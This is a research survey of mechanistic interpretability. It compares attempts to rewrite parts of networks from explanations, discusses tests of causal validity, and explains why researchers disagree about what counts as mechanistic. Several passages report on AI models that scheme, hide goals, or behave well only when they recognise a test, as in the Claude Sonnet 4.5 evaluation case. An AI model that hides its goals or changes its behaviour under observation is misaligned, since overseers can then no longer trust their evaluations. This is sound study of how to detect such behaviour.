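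Optimisation found the pieces, so the loss figures don't measure anyone's understanding. Bushnaq and colleagues say they haven't yet explained the network's computation. They can trace how strongly one piece influences another, but nobody could calculate the model's output from those traces without running the model. They mainly lack an account of how the pieces combine inside the nonlinear functions of the MLP layers. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) continues this work with a decomposition that ties each piece more closely to the activations it reads and writes.

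### The attempts side by side

Only Paulo and Belrose's experiment tested whether fixed, written explanations could replace part of a model's computation. The "compute" figures in the table give the share of its training that the original model had completed when it had a similar loss.

| Attempt | Share of the model replaced | Source of the replacement | Performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose, transcoder only | One of 12 MLP layers in Pythia 160M | Training | About 25% of training |
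| Paulo and Belrose, with explanations | The same layer | Written explanations for when features are active, training for what they add | About 10–15% of training, similar to zeros |
| Hao | The combined effect of all 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B | A new text for each activation difference, from a trained model | Same top token 29.5% of the time |
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | The residual stream at one point in GPT-4 | Training | 10% of compute |
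| Ameisen and colleagues, 2025 | All MLP layers of an 18-layer model | Training | Same top token about half the time; exact on a chosen prompt with error terms |
| Gao and colleagues, 2025 | None; they trained new, sparse models | Training | Similar ability for 100–1,000 times the compute |
| Bushnaq and colleagues | All attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer model, about 42% of parameters | Training | 8–27% of compute with unimportant pieces removed or weakened, 82% with all of them |

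## What a successful or failed rewrite shows about understanding

Paulo and Belrose's rewritten layer performed about as badly as a layer of zeros. It is tempting to conclude that nobody understood the layer, and that a better score would have meant more understanding. Behind this is an argument with two premises:

1. If a writer can replace part of a network from an explanation alone, and the model performs as well as before, then the explanation contains everything that the part contributes to the measured performance.
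2. If a person can follow an explanation that contains all this, that person understands the part.

If both premises are true, a successful rewrite from a readable explanation shows understanding. The premises imply nothing about an unsuccessful rewrite, just as "everyone who passes this exam knows French" implies nothing about whether the people who fail it know French.

### What the writer already knew

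Whoever writes a replacement from an explanation also draws on their own knowledge, and a capable writer can use it to fill gaps in the explanation. A working replacement therefore shows only that the explanation and that knowledge were enough when combined.

Language models seem to fill gaps in this way. Researchers have trained some to describe another model's activations in words. Barez and colleagues cite recent studies that found such a model can infer what the original prompt probably was and base its description on that. The description may then be correct even though the model got little information from the activations.

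The best way to measure how much an explanation contributes to a rewrite is to run the test again without it. Suppose a network's loss is 3.00 and deleting one part raises it to 3.40. With the explanation, a writer produces a replacement that lowers the loss to 3.05, reversing 87.5% of the increase. If the same writer reaches 3.10 knowing only what kind of part is missing, that reverses 75%. The explanation then accounts for only 12.5 percentage points of the recovery.

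The writer always needs some prior knowledge to use an explanation. For example, "This part puts names in alphabetical order" is useless to a writer who doesn't know the alphabet. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore measure an explanation's length relative to a background theory that the reader already has. Relying on general knowledge such as the alphabet seems harmless. But if the writer has to guess which sorting procedure the network uses, the explanation has left out something about the network.

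### Rare behaviour and the average

A part can also do something important so rarely that the average loss barely registers it. Suppose a rewritten layer loses a behaviour that matters on one token in 100,000, and each failure adds 5 to the loss. The model then gives the right token less than a hundredth of its former probability, but the average loss rises by only

$$\frac{5}{100{,}000} = 0.00005.$$

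With a tolerance of 0.01, the rewrite could lose 200 behaviours like this and still pass.

A small test would probably miss a behaviour that occurs on one token in 100,000. Paulo and Belrose measured the loss on 10,000 prompts. The chance that 10,000 randomly chosen tokens include no case of the behaviour is $(1 - 0.00001)^{10{,}000}$, or about 90%.

This doesn't make the first premise false, because that premise covers only measured performance, but researchers do have to choose carefully what to measure. If they know about the behaviour, they can collect 1,000 examples and report the loss on them separately, which would make the rise of 5 obvious. If they don't, they can still use an optimiser to search for inputs on which the original and rewritten models disagree most. A search can miss some of these inputs, however, and the compact proofs that cover every input have so far worked only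 for very small networks.

### Several explanations that pass

The second premise is harder to defend, because two explanations can both be good enough for a rewrite and still describe different mechanisms. Separate networks can reach the same answers by different steps, as with the two formulas for $|x|$ and the clock and pizza algorithms. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues reported that many different circuits fit even a single small network.

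Four neurons are enough to see how this can happen. The network below receives two switches, $a$ and $b$, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and has to say whether exactly one of them is on:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b), \quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a),$$
$$o = h_1 - 2h_2 + h_3 + h_4.$$

It answers "yes" if $o$ is greater than 0.5.

| $a$, $b$ | $h_1 - 2h_2$ | $h_3 + h_4$ | $o$ | Answer |
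|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

One researcher keeps only $h_1$ and $h_2$, gets every answer right, and explains that the network counts the switches that are on and cancels the count if both are on. Another keeps only $h_3$ and $h_4$, also gets every answer right, and explains that the network checks whether either switch is higher than the other. Either researcher could replace all four neurons with their own formula, double its output, and reproduce the original output exactly.

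Even the label of a single neuron is ambiguous. $h_3$ is active when "$a$ is on and $b$ is off" and when "$a$ is greater than $b$", and these descriptions agree on every permitted input.

A defender of the second premise could reply that both researchers understand how to get the right answers, which may be all they need. But the difference between their formulas matters on untested inputs. If both switches are set to 0.5, the counting formula answers "yes", as the original network does, and the comparing formula answers "no". The difference also matters for editing the network, because disabling the counting neurons would leave the comparing neurons to do the task.

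### Checking the steps as well as the outputs

The theory of causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed, sets a stricter standard. The researcher states the explanation as an algorithm with named variables and specifies which network activations correspond to each variable. The network then has to match the algorithm in its intermediate steps as well as its output.

To check this, the researcher takes two inputs, a base $x$ and a source $s$. They run the algorithm on the base but give one variable, $V$, the value it has on the source. They also run the network on the base and copy in the corresponding activations, $N$, from the source. If the explanation is right, the results agree for every pair of inputs:

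$$f_{N \leftarrow N(s)}(x) = A_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(x),$$

where $f$ is the network and $A$ is the algorithm. Barez and colleagues include a swap of this kind, the interchange test, among their checks of whether an explanation is causally valid.

The counting explanation fails this test. Suppose the base has $a$ on and $b$ off, and the source has both off. According to the explanation, changing the count from 1 to 0 should change the answer to "no". In the network, replacing $h_1$ with 0 leaves $h_3 = 1$, so $o = 1$ and the answer stays "yes". The counting formula was a perfect rewrite, but the swap shows that the original network also does something else.

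This test's own weakness is the mapping between activations and variables. In the example, one neuron corresponded to one variable, but large networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers need more flexible mappings. Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that the test becomes trivial if any mapping is allowed.

Suppose a layer only passes $a$ and $b$ on to later layers, which compute the answer. Someone claims that this layer already contains the answer and translates its state $(a, b)$ into $(v, b)$, where $v$ is 1 if exactly one switch is on.

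| Layer's real state $(a, b)$ | Translation $(v, b)$ |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

Suppose both switches are on, and the researcher changes the supposed answer $v$ from 0 to 1. The translated state becomes (1, 1), which corresponds to the real state (0, 1). The later layers receive one switch off and one on, and answer "yes", as the claim predicts. The claim passes every other swap too, although the layer computes nothing, because the translation itself computes the answer that the claim says the layer computes.

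Requiring $v$ to be a weighted sum of the activations would rule this example out, since no weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ equals 1 when exactly one of them is on and 0 otherwise. But the test would then assume that networks store their variables as weighted sums, and whether they do is one of the things researchers want to find out. A reasonable compromise is to report how complicated the mapping is, just as researchers should report how many values in a rewrite they fitted to data.

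### Rewrites too long to grasp

The second premise also requires that a person can follow the explanation, and an explanation of a large model might be enormous. In the dialogue with his colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt imagined an explanation of everything a model does, written as a huge program in which people can understand the variables and each line makes sense locally. He still doubted that anyone could rule out harmful behaviour from unforeseen interactions between the lines, unless the program happened to be very cleanly organised.

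A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* similarly objects that the world is very detailed, that AI systems absorb much of that detail, and that no human can hold it all. People could look up only the details relevant to a question, but to be certain of the answer, they would also have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it, which would require accounting for all the detail.

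Ayonrinde and Jaburi value compression, so on their view a rewrite that is as long and disorderly as the network adds little to our understanding. How simple a rewrite is depends on how simplicity is measured. A lookup table with a million entries might count as a single entity, but it takes millions of bits to write down.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value co-explanation, which measures how well an explanation connects separate observations:

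$$\mathrm{CoEx}(E) = \log \frac{P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}.$$

For example, suppose eight neurons are all active on half of all tokens and all inactive on the rest. One explanation is that a shared signal switches them on together. Under this explanation, each neuron has a probability of 1/2 of being active, and the probability that all eight are active at once is also 1/2. That is 128 times the product of the eight separate probabilities, which is 1/256, so co-explanation is $\log_2(128) = 7$ bits. An explanation with eight unrelated rules, each making one neuron active half the time, scores 0. A reader could therefore learn far more from a long rewrite made up of connected rules than from an equally long list of special cases.

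Understanding a network shouldn't require one person to hold the whole explanation in mind. Nobody knows every line of a modern operating system, but engineers can find and repair the part responsible for a given fault. People could understand a long rewrite in the same way if it were well organised. Barez and colleagues propose testing this by measuring how much more often people fix a model's errors when they have an explanation than when they don't. Greenblatt's worry remains, because finding the cause of a known fault is easier than showing that no other faults exist.

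### What a failed rewrite shows

A rewrite can fail even when someone understands the part well. The writer may make mistakes, or performance may depend on a large amount of information that isn't needed to understand the mechanism.

A rewrite can fail because it lacks memorised facts, even when the researcher understands the mechanism. Suppose a layer stores 50,000 facts, such as the capitals of countries and who wrote which book, and a researcher knows exactly how it recognises a subject and retrieves the matching fact. If they describe this on one page and leave out the facts, the rewritten layer will get almost every question wrong. If they add a list of all 50,000, it may pass, but the researcher will understand the mechanism hardly any better.

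Knowledge of the facts a network stores can be tested separately from the account of how it stores and retrieves them. If the person rewriting the network received the facts as data, the test would show whether the account is right. Even better, the explanation could specify how to read each fact from the weights. If someone follows those instructions and recovers the correct facts, that is good evidence for the account.

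Facts may not be so neatly separated in practice. Neel Nanda suggested in the 2023 dialogue that factual knowledge is probably spread across many MLP layers, which would make it hard to isolate even the knowledge needed for a single multiple-choice task.

A more pessimistic possibility is that no explanation is both short enough to follow and complete enough to pass the rewriting test. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers that AI models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, in which huge numbers of parts interact through many weak connections. Meteorologists study the weather without tracking every molecule in the atmosphere. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could reduce its behaviour to a paragraph. If that were possible, they suggest, the model could probably have been far smaller.

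An explanation can be much longer than a paragraph and still be much shorter than the network's weights, though. A book-length explanation takes up about a megabyte, a millionth of the size of a terabyte of weights, and even a library of explanations could be useful.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, in which researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in one task. Those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly, so they were probably only part of the mechanism.

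Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things. He notes that biologists don't seem discouraged, and he sees any failure of current methods as a reason to look for better ones. He also gives examples of interpretability work that led to better models, including the discovery of induction heads, which helped researchers design other kinds of language model.

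Potts is right that AI researchers have much better access to their subject than biologists do, but that doesn't guarantee that a short explanation exists. Someone who could record the position of every air molecule would still have trouble summarising the weather. Potts's examples show that partial understanding can be useful, which is compatible with Hendrycks and Hiscott's doubts about complete understanding.

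If they are right, a failed rewrite may show that people lack detailed understanding of a part and may never have it. But people could still know something about the part, and could understand the model at a higher level, as meteorologists understand storms.

### The radio and the microprocessor

In his 2002 essay *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asks how far his field's usual approach would get with a broken radio. Biologists often remove a part and see what goes wrong. That can produce a long list of parts the radio needs to make sound. But the list wouldn't help much in fixing a radio whose parts are all present but badly adjusted, and nobody could build a radio from it. An engineer with a circuit diagram could fix that radio and build a new one.

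Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording later tried methods from neuroscience on a simulated microprocessor that ran video games. Engineers already know how the microprocessor works, so the picture each method gives can be checked against the right answer. Suppose removing one transistor stops one game from running but leaves the others unaffected. The transistor might carry out a step of arithmetic that only this game happens to need, so the result wouldn't show that the transistor's function is to run that game.

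Both examples favour the rewrite test over deletion alone, because finding out what breaks when a part is deleted takes less understanding than building a working replacement for it.

But someone could perfectly reproduce the computation of part of a network without knowing what role that part plays in the whole model. Bill Benzon, commenting on the dialogue by ryan_greenblatt and colleagues, recalled an example from the psychologist Steven Pinker. A customer in an antique shop finds a metal device and can't make sense of it until the shopkeeper says that it removes the stones from olives. The customer could have copied every piece of the device and still not known what it was for. The second premise is therefore more plausible if "follow" includes knowing why the steps are there.

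### How much of the performance matters

No one has yet rewritten much of a language model from explanations, so researchers have to judge partial successes. The participants in the 2023 dialogue disagreed about how high a score would be enough.

Buck Shlegeris pointed out that an explanation can recover most of the loss without covering anything that makes a model intelligent. Measured against mean ablation, the small version of GPT-2 achieves most of the performance of GPT-4, then OpenAI's flagship model. An explanation of GPT-4 could therefore get a high score by covering only what GPT-2 can do, such as basic grammar.

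Greenblatt thought that researchers would need to explain about 99% of performance in large models. He estimated that explaining less than 98% would reduce GPT-4 to the level of its predecessor, GPT-3.5, though he said he would have to check the numbers. Shlegeris suggested that the standard might have to be higher.

Nanda objected that 99% would be extremely hard to reach, because he expected models to consist largely of simple rules that interact in messy ways. He also thought that some of the missing performance could come from clumsy ablations rather than a wrong explanation. His best example at the time was an attention head in GPT-2 small that lowers the score of certain words that have already appeared. He and his collaborators could explain 77% of its effect on ordinary text, but only 30–40% with a more specific account of how it works. Shlegeris didn't consider 30–40% a complete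 explanation.

Nanda's strongest reply was that the important differences between models may be concentrated in a few places. Suppose a larger model's average loss is 0.03 lower than a smaller one's. That gap could come from a slightly lower loss on every token, or from a loss that is 3 lower on one token in 100 and no different on the rest. In the second case, researchers could explain most of the larger model's advantage by studying just those tokens.

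How much of a model researchers need to explain also depends on what they want to rule out. Greenblatt was particularly concerned about scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals while pursuing its own. If researchers haven't explained most of a model, the unexplained part could contain the scheming. Even if interpretability went well, he thought its evidence was unlikely to change his odds of scheming by more than a factor of ten. A tenfold reduction would be a large improvement but far from proof that a model isn't scheming. Someone who started at a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, would move to odds of 1 to 90, which is about 1%.

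A partial explanation can be a definite step forward. The commenter johnswentworth suggested looking for a small set of variables that almost completely determines another part of the model. This would show which influences researchers can ignore before anyone has a full mechanism. Rohin Shah replied that circuit research already aims for this but can't get to 99% with a small set.

### Usefulness and complete understanding

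Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had stopped treating complete reverse engineering as its main goal by December 2025, when *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* appeared. The team was disappointed with progress and now preferred to test its work on "proxy tasks", measurable problems that stand in for the ones it expects with future AI systems.

The change came partly from the team's experience with sparse autoencoders. During 2024, the researchers reduced the autoencoders' approximation error, but they had no way to decide what error would be small enough, or what an autoencoder with a given error could be used for. They learned more from trying the autoencoders on tasks. For example, they expected classifiers built on sparse features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this mostly turned out to be false. The autoencoders were more useful for discovering things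 nobody had thought to look for.

Google DeepMind also describes a case in which very little understanding was enough to find a serious flaw in a set of tests. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well during them. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction, the rate rose to about 8%. Nobody could have rewritten any part of the model from what the researchers knew.

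The team doesn't reject understanding as a goal. Its proxy tasks include finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model and predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. But it rejects approximation error as a measure of success, and wants to judge even ambitious reverse engineering by what people can do with the results.

The team acknowledges that tasks can also mislead researchers. A lie detector might do very well on a benchmark by recognising statements like "I should lie now", but miss a model that deceives people without saying so.

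Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, defends the goal of complete understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, where each experiment reveals little and may mislead. A proper debugger shows the programmer many wrong assumptions at once. He also argues that future AI systems will probably be very different from current ones, and that someone who doesn't know why a method works can't tell when it will stop working.

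Gao doesn't think the lack of an exact definition of full understanding should hold the field back. AI capabilities have improved quickly even though people still can't agree on a definition of general intelligence. He wants researchers to improve on the measures they have, adopt stricter ones as they go, and work towards a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, the small predecessor of GPT-2. What they learn could then help with larger models.

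The disagreement is partly about whether a better score on a partial rewrite predicts anything people care about. Google DeepMind's experience with autoencoders suggests it often doesn't. But success on a few tasks doesn't show that a method will work on unfamiliar systems, which is Gao's main concern.

Shlegeris proposed an idea in the 2023 dialogue that could address both concerns. Researchers would explain how a large model does a task that a small model does badly, then add the explanation to the small model. They would succeed if this closed 80% of the performance gap. Greenblatt mentioned programming problems of which GPT-4 solved 50% and GPT-3.5 solved 20%, so the smaller model would have to reach 44%. Basic grammar would not contribute to the score, because the small model already handles it, and the result would be a practical improvement. Greenblatt thought this would be far harder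 than anything the field had done. Shlegeris called the idea plausibly tractable, but he too suspected that an attempt would fail.

### Five separate measures

Barez and colleagues describe six research orientations, including the pragmatic and ambitious approaches, and don't think any one is best for every purpose. Others involve studying how models develop during training or asking models to explain themselves. To compare results across orientations, they propose evaluating explanations on five dimensions. The right-hand column below compares these dimensions with the rewrite test.

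| Dimension | Question | Does a rewrite test measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores given to parts match the effects of changing them? | No |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour does the explanation cover? | Yes, for the text used in the test |
| Stability | Do the findings hold with different random seeds, settings and wordings? | Only if researchers repeat it |
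| Causal validity | Are the identified parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Only partly, because different steps can give the same outputs |
| Human interpretability | Can people use the explanation to predict or correct the model? | Only if people do the writing |

Causal validity has several measures, including necessity and sufficiency. Suppose a model prefers the correct verb form by an average of 4.0 logits. If ablating a circuit reduces this preference to 1.0, the circuit's necessity is $1 - 1.0/4.0 = 0.75$. If the circuit alone produces a preference of 3.2, its sufficiency is $3.2/4.0 = 0.80$.

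Specificity compares the effect on the chosen behaviour with the effects on all the behaviours tested. If ablating the circuit also changes two unrelated behaviours by 0.6 and 0.4, its specificity is

$$\frac{3.0}{3.0 + 0.6 + 0.4} = 0.75.$$

This score depends on how many other behaviours the researchers include. If they included ten, each changing by 0.5, the same circuit would have a specificity of only 0.375. Scores are therefore comparable only between studies that use the same set of behaviours.

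Barez and colleagues concede that their measures aren't the only reasonable ones and that any pass mark may be arbitrary. Testing all five dimensions can be very expensive, especially when it involves people. The results of human studies also depend on who takes part, since an explanation that is clear to interpretability researchers may mean little to experts in other fields, and vice versa.

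## Why researchers classify the same work differently

Whether a network counts as understood depends on who is judging. The definitions leave readers to decide whether a study is mechanistic, whether a person can follow its explanation, and whether a rewrite replaced a large part of the network while keeping its performance. Careful readers can disagree about any of these, for different reasons in each case.

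### Labels that follow the authors

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability", two of which are cultural and don't depend on method. The narrow cultural sense covers any work by one particular community of researchers, while the broad cultural sense covers all research on interpreting AI models, especially language models. Both senses result from how two communities came to study the same systems.

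The older community grew out of natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. By 2016, its members were publishing analyses of what neural networks learn about grammar. They trained probes, studied attention patterns and looked for neurons associated with sentiment or syntax, and many checked their findings by intervening on the network. Their BlackboxNLP meeting, first held in 2018, quickly became one of the most popular workshops at the main NLP conferences.

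In research on image classifiers, Chris Olah's work on circuits was a departure from saliency maps. It was less of a departure in language research, which Olah and other researchers from the Circuits thread turned to in 2021. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit them with studying how pairs of attention heads interact, not just single heads, but otherwise regard their goals and methods as a direct continuation of existing work.

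Many of the newcomers came from outside NLP, or outside machine learning altogether, and joined because they believed that advanced AI could threaten human survival. Until mid-2023, they mostly shared results on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some even argued against publishing, in case the findings helped people build dangerous systems. Many NLP researchers therefore didn't know about this community. When its papers began to appear at academic conferences, the NLP researcher Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again", and others in NLP also complained that the newcomers were rediscovering old methods.

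Saphra and Wiegreffe assign papers to a community by how the lead authors entered the field. Some earlier attempts to sort papers by method gave strange results. In his 2022 guide, Neel Nanda wrote that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" from other work, and pointed to its culture and research taste. He classified activation patching as mechanistic and credited it to the paper that introduced ROME, the method for editing facts. But he classified ROME itself as non-mechanistic, although it relies on patching.

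Researchers also have practical reasons to call their work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that students need advisors and funders need people to fund. Charities linked to effective altruism have granted millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability. A researcher whose probing study would have counted as "analysis" in 2018 could gain readers and funding a few years later by calling the same experiment mechanistic. Their evidence for this shift is largely anecdotal, and Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the older community themselves. Still, these incentives would explain why the label expanded without anyone proposing a new definition.

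### Four definitions and seven hard cases

Classifying a paper by its content alone still requires a definition of mechanistic understanding. Four explicit definitions show how much the classification depends on which one is chosen.

- Saphra and Wiegreffe's broad technical definition covers any description of a model's internals.
- Barez and colleagues require a study to engage with the internals and to support causal claims by intervening on them. This is close to Saphra and Wiegreffe's narrow technical definition.
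- Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define the field as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand.
- Ayonrinde and Jaburi require explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

The table applies the wording of each definition strictly. Each case stands alone, without follow-up experiments.

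| Case | Describes internals | Internals and causal evidence | Gives an algorithm | Four conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | No | No | No | No |
| Linear probe | Yes | No | No | No |
| Logit lens | Yes | No | No | No |
| Steering vector | Barely | Yes | No | No |
| List of autoencoder features | Yes | No | No | No |
| Verified circuit | Yes | Yes | If each part has a known role | Depends on the gaps |
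| Model's written reasoning | No | No | No | No |

A linear probe fails the causal test because it shows only that information is present. Barez and colleagues say that a probe can become mechanistic once researchers use the direction it finds to intervene on the model. The same probe may then be mechanistic in one paper but not in another, so it makes more sense to classify studies than tools. A list of autoencoder features may likewise identify the variables of an algorithm, but researchers still have to show that the model uses them and work out how.

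The logit lens is a more awkward case. It takes the residual stream $h_\ell$ after some layer $\ell$ and multiplies it by the matrix that the model normally applies only at the end:

$$z_\ell = W_{\text{out}}\,h_\ell.$$

The result is the score each token would get if the remaining layers did nothing. Unlike a probe, the lens uses one of the model's own matrices and needs no training. But a top score for "Paris" after layer 10 doesn't show that the model has found the answer by then, because in normal operation the later layers also run, and one of them might suppress "Paris" or rely on something else in the stream. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that critics consider the lens a largely incomplete causal explanation.

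Kowalska and Kwaśnicka present probes and lenses as main techniques of mechanistic interpretability, though neither shows what algorithm a network uses. They acknowledge that most current research addresses only fragments of the goal of reverse engineering. Finding where a network represents something is a step towards that goal. Readers will therefore count a probing study as mechanistic if they require only a contribution to reverse engineering, but not if they require the study to have reverse engineered something.

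Steering vectors are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Adding one is a causal experiment inside the model, but it reveals little about how the model normally produces that behaviour. Some researchers therefore call work "mechanistic" if it uses a model's internals and "interpretability" if it aims at understanding, so steering a model purely to control it is mechanistic but not interpretability.

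A saliency map fails all four definitions because it describes only the input, even though computing one usually involves working backwards through every layer of the network. However, researchers can apply the same calculation to internal parts, and Barez and colleagues say this begins to overlap with mechanistic work. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency, but the community now uses gradients, the same calculation behind saliency maps, to find circuits.

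A verified circuit is the easiest case to accept as mechanistic understanding, but the strictest readers may still object. Wang and colleagues' account of how GPT-2 small chooses between two names gives roles to the attention heads but doesn't explain the MLP layers, leaving a large gap for readers who want a complete path from prompt to answer.

The reasoning that a model writes before it answers is outside all four definitions because it is text, not an internal state. It can still help cause the answer, since the model reads its own text as it continues, and a researcher can test this by editing a step and seeing whether the answer changes. Methods that train a language model to answer questions about another model's activations are harder to classify. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* describes one of them, Activation Oracles, as "closer to a learned interface over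 activations" than to a mechanistic explanation. The answers count under the broad technical definition if they describe the activations correctly, but not under the stricter ones, because an answer in words doesn't show which computation produced the behaviour.

### One probing study in several surveys

Surveys and workshops use different criteria for what counts as mechanistic, so they may classify the same study differently. One example is a study that only trains a linear probe to detect deception from a model's activations.

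BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2025) lists probing and mechanistic interpretability as separate topics, so the study would come under probing there. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) at the machine learning conference NeurIPS would have accepted it as mechanistic, because the workshop invited any paper that advances "our ability to use the internal states of neural networks to understand them". The workshop's *Reminder* (2025) widened the scope to any work that helps people understand models, including critiques, datasets and teaching materials. For the next workshop in the series, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* defines the field as "the study of how neural networks function".

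*Pragmatic interpretability*, in the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety (2025), classes probing and steering as lightweight tools for concrete safety problems, in contrast to complete reverse engineering. It estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers do this pragmatic work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines the field by its aim, which is to understand the computational mechanisms behind a network's capabilities. The probing study could qualify under that definition if the researchers meant it as a step towards finding a mechanism, but not if they only wanted an alarm.

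Barez and colleagues are strict about causal claims when they set out the scope of their survey, but a few pages later they define mechanistic interpretability as examining a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour, without mentioning interventions. Our probing study fails the first standard but arguably meets the second. The survey also has a section on tracing behaviour back to training data, which they say meets neither of their criteria but include because researchers increasingly combine it with mechanistic analysis. This is a sensible way to choose what to cover, but it shows how readily researchers relax formal criteria for practical reasons.

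Where researchers draw the boundary also affects any attempt to measure the field. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's searches of academic databases missed relevant work that didn't use the term, including work that appeared only on blogs and forums ("exclusion"), and returned papers about mechanisms in other sciences ("broadness"). Most results from PubMed, a medical database, had nothing to do with interpreting neural networks; one combined machine learning with mechanistic models of a brain tumour. In another database, Web of Science, the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" returned 23 publications for 2024, while "mechanistic interpretation" together with "machine learning" returned five. These counts are too small and too sensitive to wording to show how large the field is.

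### Whether people understand an explanation

People who agree that a study is mechanistic may still disagree about whether its explanation makes sense. Barez and colleagues observe that researchers often validate interpretability methods by intuitive plausibility instead of rigorous testing. Research on explanation has long distinguished plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which match what the model does, and an explanation can easily be one without the other.

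A common way to interpret a neuron is to collect the sentences that activate it most and look for a shared theme. In the 2021 paper *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that this method can produce convincing but wrong interpretations. They applied it to BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, using several collections of text. A neuron or combination of neurons could appear to represent one simple concept in one collection and a different concept in another. The researchers traced this partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and partly to the texts, since each collection covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences.

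A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose a neuron's activation is

$$a = 0.8\,s + 0.6\,r,$$

where $s$ measures how much a sentence is about sport and $r$ how much it is about religion. In a collection of sports reports, all the top sentences are about sport, and every reader will call it a sports neuron. In a collection of sermons, every reader will call it a religion neuron. Readers would agree perfectly within each collection and be wrong both times. Agreement between people is therefore weak evidence for an explanation if they have all seen the same examples.

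A better test is to have people predict something, because this measures what they can do and doesn't rely on whether they feel that they understand. Roland Zimmermann and colleagues did this in 2023 with individual units from nine image models. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. From more than 130,000 responses about 767 units, the researchers found that neither larger models nor larger training sets made units easier to interpret. None of the models did better than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). Even with this test, someone may recognise what a unit responds to without knowing how the network computes it.

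Human tests are too slow for the millions of features in a large autoencoder, so researchers often use one language model to write explanations and another to score them. The score measures how well a feature's description predicts its activity. In 2023, Jing Huang and colleagues examined GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and interventions on the neurons gave little or no evidence that they played the causal role described.

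Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights and found that automated interpretability scores were similar to those for trained models. Sam Marks had informally compared the two and found much better-looking features in the trained model. Both observations could be right. Information about the current token survives in a random network, so an autoencoder can find a feature for the word "stop" there, and a scorer will correctly rate "active on the word 'stop'" as a good description. That description is understandable and accurate, but it doesn't cover anything the model learned in training.

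Some computations may not have a good description in ordinary language. Barez and colleagues cite recent arguments that human vocabulary and a model's concepts may only partly overlap. If that is right, raters who insist on familiar concepts will reject accurate explanations along with bad ones. Williams and colleagues warn that empirical work can rest on unexamined assumptions about what makes an explanation good, and such assumptions are easy to miss in the word "understandable". A mathematician might find the trigonometric account of modular addition clear, while another reader might not recognise it as an explanation.

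### Vague thresholds

"Large parts" and "keeping performance" are vague in the way "tall" is. If rewriting 40% of a network counts as a large part, it would be odd to deny that 39.9% does. Repeating that step eventually leads to 1%, which clearly isn't a large part. There is no natural cutoff, so two people can know every relevant number and still classify the same work differently.

The percentage of a network that has been rewritten is also ambiguous, because it can be measured by parameters, layers, computation or effect on the loss. The same rewrite scores differently on each measure, and the loss recovered also depends on the method of deletion. If researchers agreed on a cut-off of 40%, they would still need to agree on what to measure and how.

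Readers could classify the parameter decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues differently. It covered about 42% of a small model's parameters. The compute equivalent was 82% with every piece in place, but 27% with the unimportant pieces weakened at random. One reader could reasonably say that it replaced a large part of the model and kept most of the performance. Another could reply that only the lower figure matters, because keeping every piece tests very little. A third could say it isn't a rewrite, because optimisation found the pieces.

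Disagreements also accumulate when a verdict combines several judgements. If two raters agree 80% of the time on each of three independent questions, they will agree on all three only $0.8^3 \approx 51\%$ of the time.

### Measuring agreement between raters

Researchers in many fields measure this kind of disagreement with a statistic called Cohen's kappa. If two raters each read the same 100 papers and decide whether each one is mechanistic, they will sometimes agree by luck, and kappa corrects for that.

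| | B: mechanistic | B: not mechanistic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: mechanistic** | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| **A: not mechanistic** | 10 | 30 | 40 |
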